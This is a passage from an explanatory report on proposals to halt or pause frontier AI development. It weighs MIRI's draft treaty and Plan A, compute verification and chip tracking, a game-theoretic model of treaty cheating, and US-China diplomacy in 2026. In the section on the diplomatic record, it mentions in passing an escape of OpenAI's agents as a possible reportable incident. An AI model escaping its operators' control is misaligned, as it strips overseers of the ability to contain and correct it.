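The two groups also accept different levels of risk. MIRI's researchers say a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments follow Plan A, and Rodriguez and Cox quote the comparison with "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Kokotajlo supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. A halt would be the better choice only if it lasted long enough to bring the risk well below 15% and no secret project reached superintelligence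 first.

Some supporters of a compute cap would let one international consortium train above it, but Miotti's treaty text contains no such exemption. The text gives a future agency the job of studying highly powerful AI, and it is unclear whether that agency could build models that no member may possess. A joint project might reduce the pressure to race, but MIRI's researchers argue that putting several governments in charge doesn't make the alignment problem any easier, and they would wait until it is solved.

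In the original Plan A story, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project suggested that the United States might instead start by slowing its own companies and then expand the rules into an international agreement, the earlier the better. The four domestic options they proposed that month would be a first step towards the treaty.

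### Limits on research and publishing

Article VIII of MIRI's draft restricts work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. The technical body would classify each project as either prohibited or controlled, which means it could continue under supervision. Nobody could fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

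The drafters worry most about discoveries that nobody could take back. If a researcher published a method for training a dangerous model on a few consumer computers, monitoring data centres would not stop others from using it. The drafters hope that most researchers would obey the law, and suggest that governments start by restricting funding and publication.

The line between general research and applications would be hard to draw. A better training method for a medical model might work just as well for a chatbot, and the researcher might not know this until testing it. The director's emergency power could also suddenly make a legal project illegal. Limits on chipmaking would affect products other than AI, because factories use some of the same processes to make phone chips.

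In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face a constitutional challenge. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain nuclear information as secret even if a private citizen discovers it. But courts have never settled whether that provision violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, The Progressive, over an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Congress can pass such a restriction, but it might not survive in court, especially if it covers a field with far more researchers than nuclear weapons design.

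Article IX would require each member to set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, monitor where they work, and place auditors in risky organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Interviewing each of them once a year would take about 20 interviews every working day, which two governments could easily manage. Including the roughly 70,000 people who attend leading AI conferences would raise that to 280 a day, and tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Officials could probably watch the small group that builds frontier models, but, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers could easily escape notice.

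*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, makes a similar point about "Plan S", the AI Futures Project's alternative to Plan A. Plan S is a nearly complete pause in which AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning and progress slows at least tenfold. The reviewer expects this to require massive, intrusive AI-assisted surveillance, and expects people to argue far more about what counts as forbidden research than they do with cloning. AI might also become good enough to enforce the ban only shortly before it became too dangerous to stop.

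A tenfold slowdown would be very valuable if governments could achieve it, because twenty years under the ban would then bring only as much progress as two years do now. MIRI assumes that efficiency currently triples each year, so developers would become nine times more efficient over those twenty years. A legal run of 10^24 FLOP would then match one of about 9 × 10^24 today. Without the slowdown, efficiency could rise 27-fold in three years.

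Plan A, by contrast, would require companies to publish almost everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo says this would improve safety research and make dangerous practices easier to spot. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* makes a similar argument: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that." Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms if they had to share them with competitors.

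But a secret project could read the same papers, so Plan A depends on keeping such a project from getting enough chips to use what it learns. The LessWrong reviewer became more nervous about this after reading the plan. MIRI's approach would do better if a breakthrough greatly reduced the number of chips required, and Plan A's would do better if outside scrutiny turned out to be essential for finding alignment failures, but nobody knows which is more likely.

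Scher and colleagues answer the broader fear of surveillance by arguing that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it, which would endanger freedom far more than chip inspections. They would also limit the new powers with narrow legal authority, public reporting and oversight by several countries. Their comparison is persuasive for someone who thinks superintelligence is close, but much less so for someone who doubts this or thinks milder regulation could prevent such a concentration of power without monitoring scientists.

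### Force against outsiders

Article XII, the most contentious part of MIRI's draft, allows "Protective Actions" against any state or company, inside or outside the agreement, on credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Members would normally try trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first. If these failed, or there was no time for them, a member could sabotage computers, seize chips or use military force to destroy AI hardware. Because a developer that breaks the training limits is presumed to want superintelligence, one large illegal training run could justify an attack.

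The article also requires force to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it couldn't use the attack to annex territory or change a government. Members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack, even if another member had bombed data centres belonging to them.

A treaty doesn't normally bind countries that haven't joined it, so Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far it allows a country to strike first. Invoking it over the training of an AI model would be an unusually broad use of the article.

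A strike could also start a war. If the data centre were in a country with nuclear weapons, such as Russia, destroying it might cause the kind of catastrophe that the agreement was meant to prevent. Many data centres are also near cities, although the drafters think attackers could disable them without much harm to people nearby.

The drafters reply that countries already use force to stop dangerous technology. They point to Stuxnet, the computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel to damage Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and to the two countries' airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that a written rule would make the threat of force more credible, so members would be less likely to have to use force. They say the rule would also give members a standard for judging abuses. They consider a single superintelligence built outside the agreement to be as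 dangerous as a large-scale nuclear war, and anyone who agrees would find the risk of a smaller war easier to accept.

The threat might deter some projects, but the safeguards are weak. If the alternative is the death of everyone on Earth, almost any attack could be called proportionate. The attacker would also judge the evidence on its own, and the council would review its decision only after the attack. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

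Plan A also relies on destruction as a deterrent. If the deal broke down, members would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody could restart the race with far more computing power than before. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that they would go through with it. As with nuclear deterrence, the United States might leave China's data centres alone for fear of losing its own, even after China had broken the deal. A country that expected this would have less reason to keep its promises.

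### The costs MIRI accepts

Scher and colleagues at MIRI concede that their agreement would have serious drawbacks. The world would give up the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and the AI industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could leak commercial or military secrets, and governments could misuse their new powers over computers and researchers. The researchers accept these drawbacks because they think the race to superintelligence is more dangerous. Their case is therefore much weaker for people who consider extinction very unlikely, although Scher and colleagues note that a halt could also reduce other risks, such as mass unemployment and the misuse of AI in war.

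The drafters also accept a weaker halt to preserve some of AI's benefits. Leaving the chips in place lets people keep using today's models, but would also let a country that broke the agreement start training quickly. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving other countries much more time to respond. The drafters decided that this extra time wasn't clearly worth the loss of AI services people already use. Their choice makes the agreement easier to accept, but inspectors would have to notice a violation within days or weeks.

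## How compliance would be checked

Many opponents of a pause doubt, with good reason, that inspectors would notice a violation at all, let alone within days or weeks. A training run is only software, and a data center looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers. Nuclear inspectors can detect traces of material even at undeclared sites, but a finished training run leaves little except a file that its owner can copy. AI chips are small, factories make millions of them a year, and smugglers already trade in them. The ideas that make training cheaper are in researchers' heads. A cheating government could also use its intelligence services to hide the project.

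Some of the evidence for this objection comes from people who want a pause. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of hardware limits, tracking systems and laws that would let governments stop large training runs. The paper concedes that developers can increasingly spread a run across distant groups of chips. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers trained models this way with comparable results, using about a hundredth of the connection speed that large runs had needed before.

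Supporters of a pause reply that inspectors can monitor hardware instead of software. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that inspectors can find and count chips, and governments can keep them from people who break the rules. *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 review of eight proposals, found that half specify no compute threshold and concentrate on verification. The review also lists two that prohibit processing speeds above 10^19 or 10^20 operations a second, roughly the peak of 10,000 or 100,000 H100s. Inspectors could check a speed limit by counting chips, without knowing what the chips were running.

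### Finding the chips that already exist

Under MIRI's plan, each government would order owners to declare their clusters, then compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chipmakers, server manufacturers and distributors. Even a secret military project probably bought its chips from a company that kept records. Officials could also interview the technicians who build and cool data centres, run sting operations against smugglers, and offer to buy chips from owners who would rather sell than move them.

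Other countries would want to check that a government had looked properly for chips and wasn't hiding any of its own. The table lists the cluster sizes for which Scher and colleagues rate each method very useful to foreign verifiers.

| Method | Smallest cluster, in H100s | What it needs first | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 | Nothing new | Little that isn't already visible |
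| Electricity monitoring | 10,000 | Data from power companies | Little, since the data isn't very sensitive |
| Site inspections | 100 | Permission to enter | Equipment, layout and security |
| Sales records | 16 | An order to hand them over | Customers and the size of their orders |
| Whistleblowers | 16 | Safe channels and offers of asylum | Whatever the person knows |

Large sites are easier to detect than small ones, largely because they use more electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling. Such a site needs large transmission lines, which are visible even on public satellite images. Scher and colleagues would also send inspectors to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use enough power to disguise a data centre. A thousand H100s draw 0.7 megawatts, about as much as several hundred homes, and wouldn't stand out in an industrial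 area.

These ratings are the drafters' judgements, and nobody has tested the methods together against a country trying to hide its chips. Smuggling suggests that current sales records and export controls miss many chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, a wide range because outsiders know so little. Even 100,000 H100s, running together at 40% of peak speed, could complete a training run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.

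But a smuggled chip isn't necessarily hidden from the government of the country it ends up in, and 100,000 chips in one place would be easy to spot. The danger depends on how many chips someone can use together without attracting attention. If a developer had to keep its chips in separate groups of 1,000, each group would need about a month to finish the same run. Distributed training is worrying because it would let those groups work together on a single run.

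Finding the largest sites could take days or weeks, but MIRI's timetable assumes that before the agreement begins, governments will have tracked clusters of more than 1,000 H100s, prepared buildings to receive chips and trained inspectors. A government that had done none of this would start well behind schedule.

### Following new chips

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces around 90% of the most advanced processors, and most AI chips probably come from only two or three of its plants. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips use. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to factories there too.

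Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving each chip a cryptographic identifier and recording every change of owner in a central registry, so that the chip can be followed from the factory to a declared data centre. American rules on "conflict minerals" offer a precedent, as they already require companies to trace tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold through complicated supply chains. A registry would reveal who was buying chips and how many, information that companies and armed forces might want to keep secret. The paper doesn't say when a registry could be running, but setting one up would require agreement on standards more than new science.

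Tracking new chips also makes the hidden stock less important over time. AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so a secret project that couldn't replace its chips would gradually lose computing power. Better algorithms would counteract this loss by letting the project do more with its remaining chips.

A developer could also rent chips instead of buying them. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require cloud companies to verify the identity and purpose of anyone renting a large amount of compute, as banks do with their customers. The US Commerce Department has already proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers. Regulators can punish companies that check carelessly, but they may discover the failures years later. In 2024, the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for serious failures in its customer checks.

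### Inspecting data centres

An inspector inside a large data centre can easily recognise it by its racks of servers and cooling equipment, but it is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. Under MIRI's draft, monitoring would begin with people on site, supported by tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

This would be a large operation, but governments already run similar ones. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear sites worldwide. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Under a 1987 arms treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could watch each other's former missile factories for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles as they left. Those inspectors never had to go inside. Monitoring a data centre from its perimeter would give inspectors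 some clues, but probably not enough assurance that it was complying.

The main obstacle to inspections is the need to protect secrets. A foreign inspector in an American data centre might learn about a company's training methods, its customers' private data or military work. MIRI's draft lets sensitive sites use more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors less often. That makes the agreement easier for armed forces to accept, but a government planning a secret project would probably put it at such a site.

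MIRI's fallback is to switch off chips when inspectors can't tell what they are being used for. This is the easiest condition to check, because chips that are off draw almost no power and give off almost no heat. But people would lose the AI services those chips provided.

### Telling training from serving customers

A halt on training that still lets people use existing models requires inspectors to tell the two activities apart. Chips training a model constantly exchange information about how to adjust its parameters. When a model answers customers, the chips can work in small groups that exchange little data with each other. Inspectors could therefore require the owner to connect these groups only with slow cables, so that the chips could run existing models but not train large new ones together.

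Scher and colleagues based this on 2025 algorithms, and progress in distributed training weakens it. Reinforcement learning also weakens it, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks, which looks the same as serving customers. Slow cables would still make a large run harder, and inspectors could install them within months. But Al Ramiah and colleagues would use them only alongside a method that tracks total compute.

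A stronger method is for the operator to declare every job and for inspectors to rerun some of them and compare the results. An operator who had trained a model but declared the job as customer service could be caught if inspectors picked that job. But inspectors would need access to the code and data, at least inside the building. They would also need a separate way to confirm that the operator had declared everything, such as comparing the declared work with the power the site had used. This method is similar to auditing companies' compute logs, except that the government might be helping the company cheat.

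*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a workshop paper from the same year on detecting hidden training through telemetry, the operating data that machines transmit. A method that works in a laboratory would still have to detect training by an operator who knew about the method and had a government's help.

In 2025, the drafters wrote that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence just by running, so inspectors could mostly ignore what the models were doing. If Amodei is right that AI is now speeding up the development of its successors, inspectors would also have to check whether existing models were doing AI research. That would be hard, because a model writing training code looks much like one writing any other program.

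### Checks built into chips

Chips that could report or limit their own use would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare several designs:

| Design | How it works | Research still needed, as of 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A chip stops or slows after a set number of operations until its owner gets a new licence | Up to a year | A skilled attacker could alter the software or forge a licence |
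| Fixed sets | Only a limited number of chips can exchange data quickly | Less than a year | Developers can train over slow connections |
| Model locking | The chip encrypts a trained model, which then runs only on approved chips | One to five years | The developer can still misuse the model internally |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | A second processor, sealed in with the chip, records and limits its work | Several years | Nobody has built it at scale |

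Offline licensing is the most practical of these in the short term because a manufacturer could add it to existing chips by updating their built-in software (firmware). Intel already uses a similar system to switch on paid features in its Xeon processors. But an owner could refuse the update, and a well-funded government could probably defeat the licensing, so it would work better against a start-up than against a major power.

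The sealed processor is much more ambitious. It would keep a running count of the operations behind each partial result and pass the count along as a digital receipt. An inspector could add up the receipts to calculate how much compute had gone into a finished model without reading the model or its training data. This would solve much of the secrecy problem, which is why so many proposals call for something like it. But every government involved would have to trust the design, and a developer could still get around limits on individual chips by dividing a large run into smaller ones unless the receipts covered all of them.

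Scher and colleagues estimate that developing checks secure enough for this purpose would take two to five years. In November 2025, they knew of no significant progress since an estimate made more than a year earlier. Adding the checks to existing chips might take another one to two years, for a total of three to seven, if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Chips with built-in checks could later free inspectors from visiting every site, but inspectors would still have to do the initial search.

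### Watching researchers

Limits on research are the hardest to check, because a better training method may begin as a few lines of mathematics. Within months, officials could set up most of the interviews and monitoring in MIRI's draft. The interviews would be intrusive and could expose trade secrets to a rival country, so the researcher's own government could have a representative present.

The drafters want to offer researchers benefits as well as threaten them with penalties. They cite a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed in peaceful work, so that fewer would be tempted to sell what they knew. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad, and companies couldn't use confidentiality agreements to silence them.

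These measures might work well for frontier research, because few people can lead it. In 2025 the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant amount of compute. Many more people would have to join or support a large secret project, and any of them might talk. If, for example, each person had a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, independently of the others, a project of 500 people would have a 99% chance of exposure within the year, while a group of five would have a 5% chance.

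The drafters acknowledge that some research may need only a small group. If the group used an unapproved method in a supervised training run, inspectors might notice the result, but not if the group kept its runs small. Interviews wouldn't help much either, since an interviewer can't tell whether someone is keeping an idea secret.

### How much time a discovery would leave

Discovering a violation doesn't end it. Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's nuclear declarations in the 1990s, but the country later built a bomb. Other governments need enough time to respond before the violator gains a decisive advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models how that time shrinks during a pause.

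Gan's model has two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. They agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months but continue safety research. Before the pause, the follower gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader's work. If the follower cheats while the leader complies, it has less left to learn from the leader as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to close the gap instead of six.

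The pause doesn't stop either country from adding chips. As in Gan's model of a single lab, compute doubles every six months, which is enough to double the speed of research in a year. A follower that cheats in month 12 therefore catches up in 8.6 months, and one that cheats in month 24 catches up in 5.7. The leader still looks as far ahead as before, but it has less than half as much time to react.

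Each country decides whether to keep the agreement by comparing four payoffs, which combine survival, control over the future and the cost of development:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Suppose monitoring uncovers cheating at an average rate of m times a month. The chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that is caught ends up in a race worth 1.0, and one that isn't gets 3.2. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when mw is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.

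More monitoring makes cheating less attractive, but a monitoring level of m also lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Neither country will give up more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 gives the shortest response time that can support the agreement, about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on both countries would rather race than accept the monitoring the agreement needs.

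| Version of the model | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| Main example | Month 18.9 |
| Two-month delay in responding | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never possible |

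Matched safety research helps because it makes the agreement safer and therefore more valuable to both countries. With cheaper monitoring, the model stops applying after month 31.8, because too little of the 36-month pause remains for a country that cheated to catch up before the pause ends. Cooperation therefore doesn't necessarily fail after that month.

In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of detection is enough at the start to deter a country from cheating, but 68% of any attempts would still succeed. A government that feared extinction would want a much lower success rate. By Gan's formula, holding it to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, and countries would pay for that only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

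The dates are illustrations, not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence about what real governments value or what inspections would cost. The model assumes that findings are always true and public, and it leaves out the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors in, which might matter more to a government than money. The model also shows only that cooperation is possible, so the two countries could still end up racing.

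The results also depend on how dangerous a race would be. In the main example, Gan sets a race's risk of catastrophe at 40%. In the model's own simulations the risk is 80%, so high that the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. With the simulated risks, cooperation can last only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after safety research has made the threat to restart believable.

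Gan's central point is that the response time shrinks as chips accumulate. This would hold even if the exact numbers were different, but only if countries add chips during the pause. MIRI's draft would let the treaty's council cap chip production, and a tight cap would make the response time shrink much more slowly. Plan A's five-year pause would need a similar cap or much cheaper monitoring.

### Which limits inspectors could check

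Governments could check some limits with existing methods. They could find most very large clusters, track new chips from the main factories and confirm that a data centre was switched off. A pause within one country would be easier to check, because its courts can order companies to hand over records and only a few companies train frontier models. The objection that nobody could enforce a pause is therefore wrong for the largest training runs, at least while frontier models need thousands of chips.

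It is harder to verify that a busy data centre isn't training anything. Inspectors with constant access could probably catch a large run, but nobody has tried their methods against a determined government. Secure checks built into chips would make verification cheaper and less intrusive. If those checks take three to seven years to develop, they would arrive too late to extend a pause like the one in Gan's main example, which is a strong reason to develop them before any agreement starts.

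Clusters of a few dozen chips may always be hard to find, and small-scale research on algorithms may never be verifiable without surveillance that most democracies would refuse. Stop AI's eventual cap of 10^12 FLOP would be unenforceable, since an ordinary laptop can exceed it in seconds. MIRI's research ban could still discourage people who want to keep their jobs and publish their work, but other countries could never be sure that everyone was obeying it. Each undetected discovery would reduce the number of chips a secret project needed, until the project was too small for inspectors to expect to find.

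## Whether governments would agree, and what happens if one stops alone

Inspectors can check an agreement only after governments have signed it, and the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, are competing over the same technology. Opponents of a pause say that a country that stops alone will hand the lead to its rival.

### The race objection

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that "we can put guardrails" but didn't name any, and blamed unidentified "negative forces" for warning of "things that won't happen". Nine days later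 he told the UN that the United States was leading China "by a lot", Roll Call reported.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use to break into computers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Some people who want a slowdown also worry about China taking the lead. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", according to TechRadar's feature *Pacing the Frontier* (which has the same title as the AI employees' letter). This is partly why he puts a global agreement last among his three steps.

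The strength of the objection depends on whether the winner would control the technology. Trump assumes it would, while many pause campaigners think nobody would. Suppose a government values winning and keeping control of AI at 1, and values either losing the race or losing control at 0. This favors racing, since extinction is surely worse than coming second. If the government expects an 80% chance of winning, and thinks the winner would lose control with probability q, racing is worth 0.8(1 − q). If it values a joint pause at 0.6, the pause is better than racing when q is above 25%.

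These numbers are invented, but they show that the dispute isn't only about trusting China. A leader who puts q near zero and expects to win might reject even a pause that China was certain to honour. Better inspections wouldn't change that leader's mind, though evidence that companies were losing control of their models might.

### How much time the lead would buy

Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that the United States leads China by about six months. China would catch up in that time if every American company stopped training and Chinese companies continued at their present speed. Anthropic's six-week delay, extended to all American companies, would use up about a quarter of the lead, and the six-month pause that the 2023 letter requested would use up all of it. The United States would fall behind during the open-ended halt that PauseAI wants, or the decades-long one that MIRI thinks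 might be necessary, unless China agreed to stop too.

Chinese companies might slow down if they had no new American AI models to learn from. At half their present speed, they would take a year to close a six-month gap, and at a quarter, two years. Gan's model, which assumes the follower gets most of its progress by copying, also gives a catch-up time of one year.

Trump's claim of a large lead weakens his case against a short pause, because a country that is far ahead risks less by waiting. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips, though a lead in chips is different from a lead in models. DeepSeek has shown that a Chinese company can train a strong model with relatively little compute.

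China could narrow the gap during an American pause without taking the lead, because the United States would still have its chips and researchers and could resume training if China got too close. But American officials would have to notice in time, and a Chinese company's best internal model might be months ahead of its public ones. A new training run would also take months to produce anything, so a government that wanted to keep a three-month lead would have to end its pause well before the gap shrank to that size.

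### Pausing together, or when others do

The most direct reply to the race objection is for countries to stop together, as Team Human proposes. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". John Strand, who owns a cybersecurity company, told TechRadar that limits adopted by one company or country will be hard to maintain until both governments and the leading labs negotiate together.

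A joint pause answers the objection if the United States and China both obey it, but campaigners still have to explain why both governments would sign. The leader would give up its chance to win outright, and the follower would accept staying behind. China might be more willing to stop after catching up, when the United States would have less of a lead to protect but possibly more reason to fear losing. Waiting for that moment would mean continuing the race campaigners want to stop.

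A government could also promise to pause on condition that others do, much like the pledge that Stop the AI Race wants from companies. Congress could pass a law that took effect only when China had adopted an equivalent one. The only risk to the United States in acting first would be that China might cheat after both laws took effect. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had a similar condition. It could take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. A single country could block it by staying out only if it used more than a third of the chemicals.

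Conditions that name particular countries are riskier. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and two of them, the United States and China, still haven't. An AI pause would have the same weakness, because it could hardly work without those two countries. A conditional pause would therefore protect a government that was willing to stop, but would give an unwilling one little reason to join.

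### Slowing down at home first

Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown in the United States alone would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and weaker models and algorithms to steal. If this effect were strong enough, the United States could slow down without losing its lead. For example, if American companies worked at half speed and this also halved the speed of Chinese companies, Chinese companies would take twice as long to reach the current American level, and the gap wouldn't close.

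If Chinese companies rely on American work to improve their AI models, an American slowdown would slow them too. This is the most useful argument for a government that wants to slow down but can't get an agreement. It also means that racing ahead achieves less than it seems to, because part of each American advance helps China. But nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they depend on American work. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models (trained on their outputs), but DeepSeek also developed methods that American companies have studied. During a slowdown, Chinese companies could keep learning from the American models already on sale until they caught up. After that, they would have little left to copy, and the slowdown would no longer hold them back.

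The United States could lengthen its lead in other ways while its companies slowed down. On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. China can still buy Nvidia's H200 with a licence, though Bessent says it has ordered few. Tighter restrictions might give the United States more time for a domestic pause, but they could also convince Beijing that the talk of safety was a way to hold China back.

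President Nixon set a precedent for stopping alone in 1969, when he ended the American offensive biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His decision helped bring about the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, but the United States gave up little by stopping because it had nuclear weapons and considered biological ones unreliable. The precedent supports a unilateral AI pause if superintelligence would be uncontrollable and therefore useless as a weapon, but not if the first country to build one could use it to dominate the rest.

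Greg Casar answers critics of a domestic pause by saying that other industries don't set their own limits, but he doesn't address foreign rivals. He could strengthen his reply by pointing out that Congress regulates drug and aircraft makers even though they have foreign competitors. He would still need to explain what happens if China continues, because an American drug company that loses sales to a foreign rival doesn't put the country's defence at risk. The argument about copied models would support his position better.

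### What one government did in June 2026

The Trump administration has already forced an American company to take frontier models off the market. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare described these events in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. An executive order from the same month had called for a "voluntary framework" for government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

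This is strong evidence that the US government can act quickly against a leading developer without a treaty or a new law. It also shows that a president who rejects a general slowdown may still intervene against particular models.

But the order stopped Anthropic from offering two models for nineteen days. It didn't require Anthropic to stop training other models or using its models internally. Export controls mainly govern who may receive American technology, so they would be a poor legal basis for ordering a company to stop building a model for its own use. The government would probably need a broader power from Congress to impose a domestic pause. The episode also provides little evidence about the race, because Anthropic could continue its research throughout.

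### The diplomatic record of 2026

TechRadar reported that Beijing called the September appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Guo was objecting to the hostile framing, which is understandable given Amodei's remarks about a Chinese lead. In the quoted remarks, China neither ruled out nor offered a mutual slowdown.

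Less than two weeks later, Xi made a state visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records both promises in its seventh point. The dialogue covers the "risks and benefits" of AI, and the next exchange is due in November. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

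The White House's own fact sheet described the same dialogue and channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the fact sheet also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry's English text still uses "AI". Neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. Under a broad definition of an incident, the United States might have to report something like the escape of OpenAI's agents, while under a narrow one it might have to report only an attack on China.

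CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might help keep disputes from escalating. MIRI's hypothetical route to a treaty includes secure channels between officials as an early step. But such a channel could also serve two governments that intend to keep racing and only want to avoid an accidental conflict.

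Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke reported in December, in *The AI arms race has a new front*, that Trump said the two had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported a broader plan to improve relations between the two countries.

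Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. In 2024, by contrast, the Biden White House stated in writing that Biden and Xi had agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

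| Point | Written record | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments, September | What it will discuss beyond "risks and benefits" |
| Incident channel | Both governments, September | Which incidents count and what each side must disclose |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | White House fact sheet | Whether China will use the term |
| Humans involved in military decisions | None released after the November talks | What counts as involvement and how anyone would check |

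None of these points would limit how either country trains AI. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Both countries can promise to keep a human involved in an attack while building the most capable models they can. The talks suggest that the two governments can discuss AI risks, but they are weaker evidence that either is willing to slow down. The next test may come in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne.

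### The precedents activists cite

Team Human points out that countries have already limited nuclear weapons, protected the ozone layer and eradicated smallpox. Smallpox is the weakest of these comparisons, because hardly anyone benefited from the disease, whereas governments expect large economic and military benefits from AI.

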